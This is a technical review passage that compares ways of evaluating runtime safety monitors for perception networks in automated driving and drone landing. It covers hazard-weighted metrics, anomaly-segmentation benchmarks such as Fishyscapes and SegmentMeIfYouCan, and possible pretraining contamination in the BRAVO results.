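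On MNIST, the remaining error rate fell from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout could lower it further but reduced accuracy by almost four percentage points. The researchers warn that differences on MNIST are often due to a handful of images.

On traffic signs, the ensembles performed best, and learned confidence, dropout and the softmax score performed about equally well. The softmax score did better than the researchers had expected, but its curve ended early. None of the thresholds they tried, up to 0.995, brought its remaining error as low as the other methods could. An overconfident network can give many of its errors scores above 0.995, so testing more thresholds between 0.995 and 1 might have extended the curve.

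The comparison was not entirely fair because the methods ran on different networks. Learned confidence ran on VGG16, a deeper network, because it worked considerably better there, while the results for the other methods come mostly from a simple six-layer network. Dropout and the softmax score worked better on the small network. On VGG16, the dropout passes hardly differed from one another, and the softmax score was much less useful for reducing errors on CIFAR-10. Using either network for every method would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. Learned confidence's second place on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank on a carmaker's network.

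Evidential learning is also missing from the traffic sign results because it did not perform reasonably well with either network, although it had been almost as good as dropout on CIFAR-10. For choosing a method for a car, this failure matters more than any result on digits, since the signs were the only road images in the test.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The study used small networks and images that each contained one object to classify. Its test images came from the same collections as its training images, so it did not test fog or unknown objects. The two rates remain useful because they apply to any mechanism that accepts or rejects outputs.

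### From errors to hazard

Both rates count every error equally, regardless of severity. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give the example of a road sign classifier, where mistaking a speed limit of 30 for one of 20 is less severe than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30. Weiss and Tonella's definition of a good uncertainty estimate also leaves out severity for classifiers. It requires the estimate to rise with the likelihood of an error when a network predicts a class, but with the size of the error when it predicts a quantity.

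Guerin and colleagues instead start from what happens after a prediction. At each time step k, the car and its surroundings are in some state z_k. A safety reward r_S(z_k) states how safe that state is, so it is very low during a collision. A mission reward r_M(z_k) states how well the car is getting on with its journey. Adding up the rewards from the step after the prediction to the end of the episode, T, gives two returns:

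safety return R_S = r_S(z_{t+1}) + … + r_S(z_T)

mission return R_M = r_M(z_{t+1}) + … + r_M(z_T)

These returns can be compared for three versions of the system: the network alone (f), the network with its monitor (f, m), and an imaginary network that is always right (f\*). With E for the average over all situations in the ODD, weighted by how likely they are, the three metrics are

safety gain = E[R_S(f, m) − R_S(f)]

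residual hazard = E[R_S(f\*) − R_S(f, m)]

availability cost = E[R_M(f) − R_M(f, m)]

The term R_S(f, m) cancels when safety gain and residual hazard are added:

safety gain + residual hazard = E[R_S(f\*) − R_S(f)]

The right-hand side is the hazard of the network without a monitor, so the sum must be the same for all monitors of one network on the same test set. Readers can check a published table of results by comparing these sums.

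Nobody can compute these averages exactly, because that would require predicting everything that could follow from each camera frame and knowing the right output for every situation in the ODD. Guerin and colleagues therefore estimate the returns with a simpler rule and average them over a labelled test set, which has to represent the ODD. The simplest rule sets the safety return to 0 for a missed error and 1 otherwise, and the mission return to 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. In the opening example, the safety gain is 0.04 (40 caught errors), the residual hazard is 0.01 (10 missed errors) and the availability cost is 0.06 (60 false alarms). Under this rule, the residual hazard equals the remaining error rate.

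### When the monitor that catches fewer errors is safer

The metrics differ from plain error counts once errors have different weights. Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. Twenty of the errors are grave, such as a missed pedestrian just ahead, and have a hazard of 1. The other 80 are minor, such as a parked van labelled as a lorry, and have a hazard of 0.1. Without a monitor, the hazard is (20 × 1 + 80 × 0.1)/1,000 = 0.028. Two monitors produce these results:

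| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Grave errors caught (of 20) | 5 | 18 |
| Minor errors caught (of 80) | 75 | 42 |
| False alarms (of 900 right outputs) | 30 | 90 |
| Remaining error rate | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Remaining accuracy rate | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| Safety gain | 0.0125 | 0.0222 |
| Residual hazard | 0.0155 | 0.0058 |
| Availability cost | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Monitor A leaves almost three times as much hazard as Monitor B because it misses 15 of the 20 grave errors. But A catches more errors overall, 80 compared with B's 60, and has the better remaining error rate and remaining accuracy rate, so an engineer who looked only at those measures would choose it.

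B provides a greater safety gain, but it also interrupts the function unnecessarily three times as often. The metrics measure the safety gain and these interruptions separately but don't determine how many interruptions a given gain is worth.

If each false alarm adds a hazard c because the car brakes hard in traffic, A's safety gain becomes 0.0125 − 0.03c and B's becomes 0.0222 − 0.09c. A is then the safer choice when c is above about 0.16. When c is above about 0.25, B's gain is negative, so the car would be safer without it. Guerin and colleagues criticise selective risk because it cannot account for this kind of harm. The remaining error rate has the same limitation.

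### A classifier, a drone and a car

Guerin and colleagues calculated the metrics in two ways for each of three systems to see how much the results depend on the definition of hazard.

For image classification, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10, which reached 79% accuracy, and tested it with changes in brightness. They built two monitors from isolation forests, with thresholds that rejected 30% of the training images. One examined features inside the classifier. The other took its features from an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. With every wrong output counted as a hazard of 1, the results were as follows:

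| Source of the features | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

Safety gain and residual hazard sum to 0.324 and 0.325, which agree apart from rounding. The autoencoder version removed more hazard but raised about twice as many false alarms.

The monitors can be compared with one that rejects images at random, a baseline the paper does not calculate for this test. If a random monitor rejects a share q of all images and the network gets a share h wrong, its safety gain is q × h and its availability cost is q × (1 − h). The monitor with classifier features rejected 22.8% of the images. Random rejection at that rate would have a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154, the same values the table gives for this monitor. The autoencoder monitor rejected 48.8% and had a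 safety gain of 0.184, compared with 0.158 for random rejection at that rate. Guerin and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the metrics, not to build the best monitors.

They then redefined hazard, counting every image with altered brightness as dangerous and every ordinary image as safe. The autoencoder version again had a much higher safety gain.

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes the drone, which takes a picture and looks for a safe place to land when it can no longer determine its position. A network labels each pixel of a lower-resolution copy of the picture, and the software proposes circular areas without roads or buildings. The monitor examines each proposed area at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden pixel. If no area is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it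 is. The study found this system much safer than opening the parachute as soon as a failure occurs.

Guerin and colleagues calculated the metrics on 420 images: 70 originals and five altered versions of each. They first counted how many unsafe landing areas the monitor rejected, which gave a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. They then compared the places where the drone would land with and without the monitor. A place scored 0 if it contained any road or building; otherwise, less hazardous ground scored higher. With this method, the safety gain fell to 0.108, and the residual hazard was 0.212.

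The two gains are on different scales. The first pair of values adds up to 1, so they appear to be shares of the unsafe areas only, whereas the second pair adds up to 0.320. Relative to the hazard without a monitor, the reduction was 80.5% by the first method and about 34% by the second. The difference is still large because rejecting a safe field can leave the drone with only the parachute, which may carry it onto a road. On some images the monitor makes the landing worse. The researchers did not calculate an availability cost, since a drone in an emergency has no mission left to protect.

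For driving, they simulated a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. An object detector triggers the emergency brake, and a monitor also stops the car if image contrast drops too low or if detected objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image fault:

| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
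| Frames with detector errors, and false alarms | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions, and frames in which the car keeps moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When the results were measured by detector errors, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard and rarely intervened unnecessarily. When they were measured by collisions, the monitor prevented half of the crashes that would have ended 15% of the runs, and availability fell by 80%.

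Much of this loss occurs because the simulated car, once it has braked, stays where it is until the end of the run, so one false alarm loses every remaining frame. A real car could drive on after a few seconds. However, the simulated car also stops from one frame to the next, with no braking distance, which makes the monitor's results look better.

### Later monitors compared with chance

In 2026, Dario and colleagues used the same three metrics for their runway detector, on 2,212 synthetic images without added noise or fog. They counted an image as dangerous if the detector missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place, which happened on 20.2% of images. The last column of the table shows the gain that randomly rejecting the same number of images would give.

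| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Gain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD (aircraft position and attitude) | 0.046 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD (brightness and other image properties) | 0.041 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Out-of-model-scope (internal values of the detector) | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three together | 0.097 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

The three separate monitors improve safety by almost the same amount, but the one that uses the detector's internal values is about twice as good as chance and reduces availability less than half as much as the other two. The ODD monitor is only slightly better than random rejection, but catching detector errors is not its main purpose. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

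Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, brought the metrics to recorded road scenes. Their monitor does not use the detector's internal values. It learns in which conditions the detector tends to fail and expresses them as fuzzy rules, in which a situation can belong to a category to some degree. Each category has a prototype p, for example a clear night on a city street with low brightness and contrast. The membership of new conditions o is

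μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²)

where σ describes how widely the category spreads. Membership is 1 at the prototype and 0.5 at a distance of σ. A rule then turns the conditions into a prediction that the detector is reliable or unreliable. Engineers can read these rules, which is the main attraction of the method. Training on 6,127 images produced ten categories, two of which predicted unreliable detection, and the researchers excluded those two from the ODD.

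They then tested the monitor on separate images under two definitions of error: any missed object, or only a missed car in the region directly ahead, which could lead to a collision. They compared the fuzzy monitor with three standard classifiers trained for the same task and with a random monitor. They included the random monitor because *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) had found three monitors no more accurate than a random one on 79 datasets. In the table, "total" is the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

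| Monitor | Any miss: gain | Any miss: total | Any miss: availability cost | Hazardous miss: gain | Hazardous miss: total | Hazardous miss: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.396 | 0.236 | 0.00152 | 0.00380 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.475 | 0.208 | 0.00218 | 0.00567 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.414 | 0.206 | 0.00114 | 0.00494 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.475 | 0.050 | 0.00480 | 0.00567 | 0.769 |
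| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.414 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.00495 | 0.032 |

According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the others while maintaining availability. The table supports only the claim about availability. The fuzzy monitor has the lowest availability cost in both tests, but it also has the lowest safety gain and caught no hazardous misses. A monitor that never intervened would have the same safety gain of 0 on hazardous misses and an availability cost of 0.

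Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the restricted ODD, which leaves little hazard to remove. That is plausible for hazardous misses, which were very rare. It does not explain the result of the other test, in which the detector missed an object in over 40% of the images and the fuzzy monitor caught only about 4% of these cases.

The totals should be equal within each test, but they are not. Converting the shares back into numbers of images suggests that the rows use different divisors. Four of the five rows fit 1,088 images with a missed object, 13 of them hazardous. The divisor appears to be all 2,626 test images for the decision tree and the fuzzy monitor, and about 2,291 for naive Bayes and the neural network, which matches the 87% of images inside the ODD. The random monitor's row fits neither pattern completely.

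If this reconstruction is right, the neural network caught 11 of the 13 hazardous misses but raised about 1,760 false alarms, while the fuzzy monitor caught none and raised 84 false alarms. With only 13 cases, adding or removing a few images would change the ranking. No monitor in the table is close to useful for this purpose, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer the fuzzy one except that people can read its rules.

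### Who decides how bad an error is?

The three metrics use hazard weights that are assumed rather than measured, such as the 0.1 for a minor error in the example above. A developer could therefore choose weights that favour their own monitor.

Guerin and colleagues reply that every evaluation contains such assumptions and that most researchers leave them unstated. For example, counting all misclassifications equally assumes that they all do the same harm, and counting unfamiliar images as hazards assumes that the network can be trusted on all familiar ones. Once researchers write the returns down, a safety engineer can check whether these assumptions suit the car. This convincingly defends their approach against the older metrics, since equal weights are no more neutral than unequal ones, but it doesn't show that any particular set of weights is right.

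The fuzzy-monitor study shows how far a stated assumption can be from real driving. Salvi and colleagues also estimated how often their detector would cause a collision with a stopped car, and they cautiously assumed that every miss leads to a crash. Yet they say the tracking software loses a car only after nine missed frames in a row, and a crash takes five more missed frames. Their estimate is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per frame, which at their rate of ten frames a second would mean a crash about every three minutes. This may be valid as an upper limit, but it is too high to help anyone decide whether the car is safe enough.

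Engineers can rely less on exact weights by trying a range of them. In the earlier example, if a minor error has hazard w and a grave one has hazard 1, Monitor A removes 5 + 75w units of hazard and Monitor B removes 18 + 42w. B removes more when w is below 13/33, or about 0.39. Two engineers who disagree on whether w should be 0.05 or 0.3 can still agree on B. If one of them thinks w should be 0.5, they have to resolve that disagreement before choosing a monitor, and testing more images won't help them do so.

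Crash data could provide a firmer basis. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes work by de Gelder and others that expresses risk as the expected number of injuries in a potential collision, so it can be compared with road crash statistics. Applying this to a monitor would also require knowing how often a particular perception error leads to a collision. According to the survey, the effect of perception errors on the safety of the whole system is an unsolved problem.

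So far, researchers have made little use of the freedom to choose weights. Dario and colleagues give every image with an error a weight of 1. Salvi and colleagues do the same within each of their two tests, but they separate hazardous misses from the rest.

Safety gains from different studies are also not comparable. The runway monitors' combined gain of 0.097 is a share of images, while the 0.075 in the driving simulation is a share of runs with a collision. Even if the units matched, the values would not be comparable because, according to Guerin and colleagues, each holds only for one network in one ODD. They consider it unrealistic to evaluate safety-critical systems without considering the application. Instead, they suggest a shared set of test scenarios, with real and simulated data, on which researchers could compare existing monitors under the same stated assumptions.

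## How are detectors of unknown objects compared pixel by pixel?

Shared benchmarks for monitors are most developed in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class, such as road or person, to every pixel of an image. Most networks in these benchmarks are trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from European cities, and have 19 classes. None of these classes fits a cow or a mattress that has fallen off a lorry, but the network must still pick one. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a network that labels a tiger "person" with high confidence.

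Detectors of unknown objects give every pixel a score for how unfamiliar it looks, and researchers compare these scores with a mask that marks the object's pixels. A single score for the whole frame would be too coarse to reveal a small object. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) uses the average uncertainty of all pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, to detect night, rain or snow. In a frame of 1280 × 720 pixels, an object that covers 100 pixels can change that average by at most about 0.0001.

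### What the benchmarks contain

Fishyscapes consists of three datasets, called Static, Web and Lost & Found. For Static, Blum and colleagues cut cows, sofas, boats and other objects out of Pascal VOC, a collection of general photographs, and pasted them into Cityscapes images. They added synthetic fog to some of the images to stop anyone cheating by comparing a test image with the original. For Web, they pasted in objects from pictures recently uploaded to the internet, and planned a new version every three months. Lost & Found contains photographs of real obstacles in side streets and car parks, taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Because these obstacles were not pasted in, the dataset can be used to identify methods that have only learned to recognise pasting.

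Participants submit a program, which the organisers run on hidden images. Blum and colleagues wanted to prevent overfitting by developers who know the test objects. Such developers could train a classifier to separate street scenes from exactly those objects, and the classifier's score would look the same as that of a method that recognises any unfamiliar object. The Lost & Found images are only partly secret, because they come from an older dataset whose obstacle labels are public.

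*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only photographs. Its RoadAnomaly21 dataset has 100 images from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of object such as animals and unusual vehicles. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps that researchers placed on roads in Germany and Switzerland. Detectors are scored there only on pixels on the road, and anything that blocks the road is an obstacle, whether or not the network knows its class. This avoids having to decide whether a van is an unfamiliar object or a kind of car.

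The BRAVO challenge tests segmentation models on both unknown objects and bad conditions. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes six sets of images. One set contains photographs of fog, night, rain and snow, and another contains photographs of unknown objects from SegmentMeIfYouCan. The other four contain 1,793 Cityscapes images in total, altered with raindrops on the lens, light flares, replaced backgrounds or computer-generated objects.

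| Dataset | Test images | Source of unknown objects | Test labels | Training on outliers | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000, plus 30 for validation | Pasted in from Pascal VOC | Hidden, as are the images | Discouraged | Pixel |
| Fishyscapes Web | New versions over time | Pasted in from the web | Hidden, as are the images | Discouraged | Pixel |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275, plus 100 for validation | Photographed | Hidden, but older labels are public | Discouraged | Pixel |
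| RoadAnomaly21 | 100, plus 10 for validation | Photographed, from the web | Hidden; images are public | Allowed, and marked in the results | Pixel and object |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327, plus 30 for validation | Photographed, placed by researchers | Hidden; images are public | Allowed, and marked in the results | Pixel and object |
| BRAVO 2024 | 1,793 altered images and two sets of photographs | Photographed and computer-generated | Scored on a server | Only listed driving datasets | Pixel |

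Developers can tune their methods on the validation images, which can affect the results. For example, *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) used the public Fishyscapes validation sets to decide which version of its network to submit for hidden testing. The rules allow this, but it means the method was already tuned for the kind of scene in which the "hidden" test objects appear. Chan and colleagues advise against tuning on their own validation images, which they consider too few to represent the test.

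### A large object can hide several small ones

Suppose a crate on the road covers 6,400 pixels when it is 10 metres away. At 80 metres, its width and height in the image are one eighth as large, so it covers 100 pixels. A test set contains one crate at 10 metres and four at 80 metres, which together cover 6,800 pixels. Method A marks every pixel of the near crate and none of the distant ones. Method B marks every pixel of the distant crates and 70% of the near one. Neither method raises false alarms.

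| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crate pixels found | 94% | 72% |
| F1 score by pixel | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Crates found | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| F1 score by object | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Method A gets the higher pixel score, but its detection of the near crate is less useful. At 100 km/h, a car reaches that crate in about a third of a second, which is too soon to brake, but takes almost three seconds to reach a distant one.

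To count objects, Chan and colleagues group neighbouring unknown pixels into components. They call a component found if its overlap with the monitor's prediction exceeds a threshold τ. Ordinary intersection over union (IoU) would cause trouble when two objects lie close together and the monitor marks both with one patch. For two crates of 100 pixels each, a patch that covers both and a 10-pixel gap has an IoU of 100/210 = 0.48 with either crate, so at τ = 0.5 both would count as missed. Their adjusted measure, sIoU, leaves out of the union any predicted pixels that correctly cover another object:

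sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |(k ∪ K̂(k)) \ A(k)|

Here k is the true component, K̂(k) is all the patches the monitor marked that overlap k, and A(k) is the pixels in other true components. The value for each crate rises to 100/(210 − 100) = 0.91, so both count as found. A marked patch is a false alarm if the share of its pixels on true objects is τ or less. The object F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FN + FP), averaged over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

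### The first results on obstacles

Chan and colleagues ran eleven methods on RoadObstacle21, which contains 388 obstacles. The table shows six of these methods. Obstacle pixels are the positive class for AUPR and FPR95, and the counts of missed and false objects use τ = 0.5.

| Method | Trained on outliers? | AUPR | FPR95 | Obstacles missed | False objects | Mean object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
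| Largest softmax score | No | 15.7% | 16.6% | 326 | 1,503 | 6.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 20.9% | 13.1% | 352 | 1,104 | 5.5% |
| Deep ensemble | No | 1.1% | 77.2% | 365 | 3,768 | 1.3% |
| Road inpainting | No | 52.6% | 47.1% | 131 | 586 | 40.2% |
| SynBoost | Yes | 70.3% | 3.1% | 185 | 363 | 40.4% |
| Maximised entropy | Yes | 85.1% | 0.8% | 177 | 158 | 54.2% |

Road inpainting repaints each patch of road from its surroundings and compares the result with the photograph, since a repainted patch will usually lack any obstacle. SynBoost re-creates the whole image from the predicted classes and makes a similar comparison. Maximised entropy retrains the segmentation network to give uncertain outputs on photographs of other things from COCO, a general image collection.

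Road inpainting missed the fewest obstacles of the six detectors, although its FPR95 was almost three times that of the softmax score. Maximised entropy had far better pixel scores but missed 46 more obstacles than road inpainting. Its object F1 score was still higher because it raised only about a quarter as many false alarms. An engineer who cares most about misses could reasonably prefer road inpainting, but couldn't tell this from the pixel scores.

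On RoadAnomaly21, the deep ensemble had an AUPR of 17.7%, only slightly better than the 14% or so that random scores would get, which is the share of anomalous pixels. In Henne and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, deep ensembles had the best trade-off. Methods designed for image classifiers generally did badly. Small objects were the hardest for every method, and the monitors often failed to mark even a single pixel of one.

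These conditions favour the methods, because the default procedure sets each method's threshold to the value with the best pixel F1 score on the test labels, which are not available in a car. On RoadObstacle21, it also deletes marked patches of fewer than 50 pixels, a limit that the researchers derived from the sizes of the true obstacles. Without the deletion, the number of false objects for maximised entropy rises from 158 to 758, which is more than two per image, while the number of missed obstacles stays at 177.

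The ranking also depends on where the images come from. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUPR of 32.9%, the best of all methods without outlier training, and image resynthesis (a simpler relative of SynBoost) had 5.1%. On RoadAnomaly21, the Mahalanobis distance fell to 20.0%, below the softmax score, and image resynthesis rose to 52.3%. According to Chan and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance does well on Lost & Found because the camera and scenery resemble those of the Cityscapes training data, so ordinary pixels stay close to that data and the obstacles stand out. The RoadAnomaly21 photographs come from all over the world, so their ordinary pixels are far from the training data too.

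### Rejecting doubtful pixels on four driving datasets

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such a change of scenery reduces a monitor's ability to catch wrong labels. The study tested three networks trained only on Cityscapes: PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab-v3+, one using the small MobileNet-v2 and the other the larger ResNet101. It ran them on images from Cityscapes, KITTI-360 (recorded in Karlsruhe), A2D2 (southern Germany) and BDD100K (the United States and Israel). All four datasets share the 19 Cityscapes classes. The study has no masks of unknown objects, so a pixel counts as an error only if the network confused one known class with another.

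The monitor computes a Mahalanobis distance from the network's 19 output values for a pixel instead of its hidden activations. The researchers fitted it to up to a million correctly labelled training pixels per class, and it rejects a new pixel if the distance to the predicted class reaches a limit. It can flag a pixel whose output values are split between classes in an unusual way. It would probably accept the tiger, because the output values for a confident "person" prediction look much the same whether or not the prediction is correct.

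Henriksson and colleagues define risk as 1 − IoU over the accepted pixels, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels that the monitor accepts. If a class has 100 true pixels and the network finds 92 of them and adds 8 false ones, the IoU is 92/108 = 0.85, so the risk is 15%, which is not the share of pixels that are wrong. For illustration, they assume that the risk must be at most 15% and the coverage at least 50%. The table shows the IoU without the monitor, then the coverage left once the monitor has brought the risk down to 15%.

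| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation (500) | 82.5%, 99.2% | 80.1%, 98.2% | 81.0%, 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, larger set (49,004) | 74.4%, 94.6% | 71.7%, 62.2% | 76.1%, 98.3% |
| KITTI-360, smaller set (12,276) | 72.8%, 86.2% | 70.9%, 46.4% | 74.7%, 93.5% |
| A2D2 (41,277) | 59.4%, 0.3% | 52.8%, 0.0% | 68.8%, 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States (3,281) | 46.9%, 0.1% | 47.6%, 0.1% | 57.5%, 0.6% |
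| BDD100K, Israel (362) | 45.1%, 0.2% | 42.0%, 0.0% | 57.3%, 0.1% |

On KITTI-360, the ResNet101 version offers a good trade-off between risk and coverage. On the smaller set, rejecting 6.5% of the pixels reduces the risk from 25% to 15%. On A2D2, the same network narrowly misses the requirement, with a risk of 15.24% at half coverage. On BDD100K, rejecting half of the pixels still leaves a risk of 28.59%, and no network comes close to meeting the requirement.

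The abstract's claim that the monitor can drastically reduce risk even on unseen datasets holds for KITTI-360, which was recorded near some of the Cityscapes cities and labelled in the same style. On the other unseen datasets, the monitor got worse along with the network. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong pixels fell from 0.88 or 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images to between 0.54 and 0.73 on BDD100K. With PSPNet, a stricter limit raised the risk on several datasets, because the monitor removed correct pixels and kept wrong ones. PSPNet was the most accurate network on Cityscapes but was less accurate than the ResNet101 version on every other dataset, so an engineer who tested only on familiar images would have chosen the wrong network.

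Several problems make these results harder to interpret. Some BDD100K cameras do not point straight ahead. A2D2 divides some classes more finely, so part of the measured error comes from labels that don't match. The researchers also set the limits separately for each image, between its smallest and largest distance. They say this is infeasible in a moving car and shows the monitor at its best. Coverage also counts all pixels equally. Road, buildings and sky fill much of a street scene, so a monitor could keep half of the pixels and still reject every pedestrian. A safety engineer would need coverage for each class, which the study does not report.

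### How far the scores have moved

Pixel scores have risen considerably since 2021. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, Chan and colleagues measured a best AUPR of 64.9% on the validation images. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision (nearly the same measure) of 93.12% and a false positive rate of 0.06%, down from 2.52% for an earlier method. The comparison is rough because papers may use either the validation or the hidden test images. Even 0.06% of a two-megapixel image is over 1,000 pixels, enough to cover ten of the distant crates. These pixels do little harm if they form a thin rim around a real obstacle, but could cause ten false alarms if they form ten separate patches on an empty road.

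On SegmentMeIfYouCan, the best values in 2021 were about 85% on both tracks. In June 2026, Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed 95.3% for obstacles and 93.8% for anomalies. These second-hand figures should be treated with caution, because the site lists the obstacle track under several names with different leaders, at 87.1%, 91.8% and 95.3%. Its object scores are even harder to use, because it gives the same best sIoU of 60.4% for the anomaly track and for that track's ten validation images.

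Developers have moved from scoring pixels to marking whole objects. In *Mask2Anomaly*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2024) argue that judging each pixel separately creates uncertainty around the edges of objects and many false positives, so their network proposes complete masks instead. *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (Zhao, 2024) uses pixel scores to prompt a large pretrained model that can outline whatever someone points to, which removes the need to choose a pixel threshold. Zhao claims average gains of about 20% in IoU and 40% in mean F1 over the previous best methods. If independent tests confirm these gains, they matter more than a further one-point increase in AUPR.

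Large pretrained models also won the BRAVO challenge, which ranks entries by the harmonic mean of two scores. One score covers accuracy on known pixels and how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, and the other covers detection of unknown objects. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so an entry with 66.3 and 22.5 got only 33.6. The winner scored 77.9, ahead of 61.2 for the runner-up on the same track and 47.1 for the best baseline. It used DINOv2, a vision model that had learned general image features from a large collection of unlabelled images, and added a single linear layer to assign the classes.

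Scores for finding unfamiliar inputs and for finding errors were uncorrelated across the submissions (R = −0.05), so the split between the two tasks also appears at the pixel level. The winning team also tried Mask2Former, a more elaborate final stage, on the largest DINOv2 network. It was better than the linear layer on the same network at finding unknown pixels, wrongly flagging 4.5% of known pixels rather than 15.3% at the threshold that caught 95% of unknown ones. But it was worse at finding errors, accepting 63.6% of wrongly labelled pixels rather than 37.6% at the threshold that accepted 95% of correctly labelled ones.

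### Has the network already seen the unknown objects?

Participants on BRAVO's first track may train only on Cityscapes, and those on the second may add six named driving datasets, but both tracks allow a network that starts from DINOv2 or a similar pretrained model. According to *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024), the first track is meant to test training with little geographical diversity. A pretrained model does not really fit that purpose, because it has already learned from pictures of things like cows, sofas and tree stumps.

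The pretraining clearly helps. The winning team compared DINOv2 with DeiT III, a network of the same small size trained on ImageNet-1K. They added the same linear layer to both and trained both further on Cityscapes in the same way. The first two rows of the table cover only unknown pixels, and the others give the combined score for each set of images.

| | DeiT III | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUPR for unknown pixels | 30.0 | 58.9 |
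| FPR95 for unknown pixels (lower is better) | 38.6 | 20.2 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan photographs | 50.1 | 83.1 |
| Computer-generated objects | 58.5 | 68.6 |
| Fog, night, rain and snow | 58.8 | 66.9 |
| Light flares | 71.4 | 70.6 |

A second team found a similar pattern. Its method scored 83.5 for unknown objects with DINOv2 features, but 64.0 when an ordinary segmentation network supplied the class outputs. Extra driving data helped much less. Adding BDD100K to the Cityscapes images raised the combined score of the DINOv2 version only from 59.4 to 60.8, and its score for unknown objects fell to 72.7.

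Among the four sets of images in the table, SegmentMeIfYouCan shows by far the largest gain. This could be because DINOv2 was trained on some of the test images, since the anomaly photographs were on the web before Chan and colleagues collected them. The gain is smaller on the computer-generated images, which were not on the web. But the two gains are not directly comparable, because the SegmentMeIfYouCan score covers only the detection of unknown objects, while the score for the generated objects also includes accuracy on known pixels, which dilutes any gain in detection. DINOv2 also learned by a different method from DeiT III, without labels, and may have better features in general. The largest DINOv2 network was slightly worse at finding unknown objects than the next largest, which is weak evidence against memorisation, as larger networks usually memorise more. Searches up to October 2026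 found no experiment that directly tests whether DINOv2 was trained on the test images.

The comparison has always had this problem to some extent. DeiT III was trained on labelled images from ImageNet-1K, which include many animals, so it had also seen some of the "unknown" objects. Maximised entropy, the best method of 2021, learned from COCO, which contains cows and sheep. In these benchmarks, "unknown" in practice means that Cityscapes has no class for the object. SegmentMeIfYouCan already marks the methods that used outlier images, and its organisers could mark the pretraining data in the same way.

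How much this matters depends on what an engineer wants to learn from the score. A carmaker may use the same pretrained model in its cars, and if the monitor flags a cow because the model has seen cows, it still prevents a collision. The web also has many pictures of mattresses, ladders and most other lost cargo. The score is misleading as evidence about objects that nobody has photographed, because the benchmark may contain few or none of them.

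A fair test of whether prior exposure explains the high scores would use objects that researchers build for the test and photograph after pretraining has ended, next to common objects of the same size at the same distance. If the detection rates are similar, prior exposure explains little of the high scores. Fishyscapes Web comes closest to this test, because its organisers planned to rerun each submitted program on objects from newly uploaded pictures. New pictures rule out memorised images, but they can still show types of objects that were in the pretraining data, such as sofas.

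## How are the mechanisms compared for object detectors and lidar?

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a benchmark can score a monitor everywhere in the image. An object detector returns only a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. If the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, a monitor that scores boxes has no score for that pedestrian to compare with its threshold.

### Why boxes are harder to score

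A detector starts with many candidate boxes, usually about 1,000 per image according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025). It then deletes duplicates and boxes with low confidence. Suppose a street scene contains ten pedestrians, and the detector keeps eight boxes, seven around pedestrians and one around a lamp post. A monitor that accepts the seven and rejects the eighth has an AUROC of 1 because it judges every box correctly, even though three pedestrians have no box.

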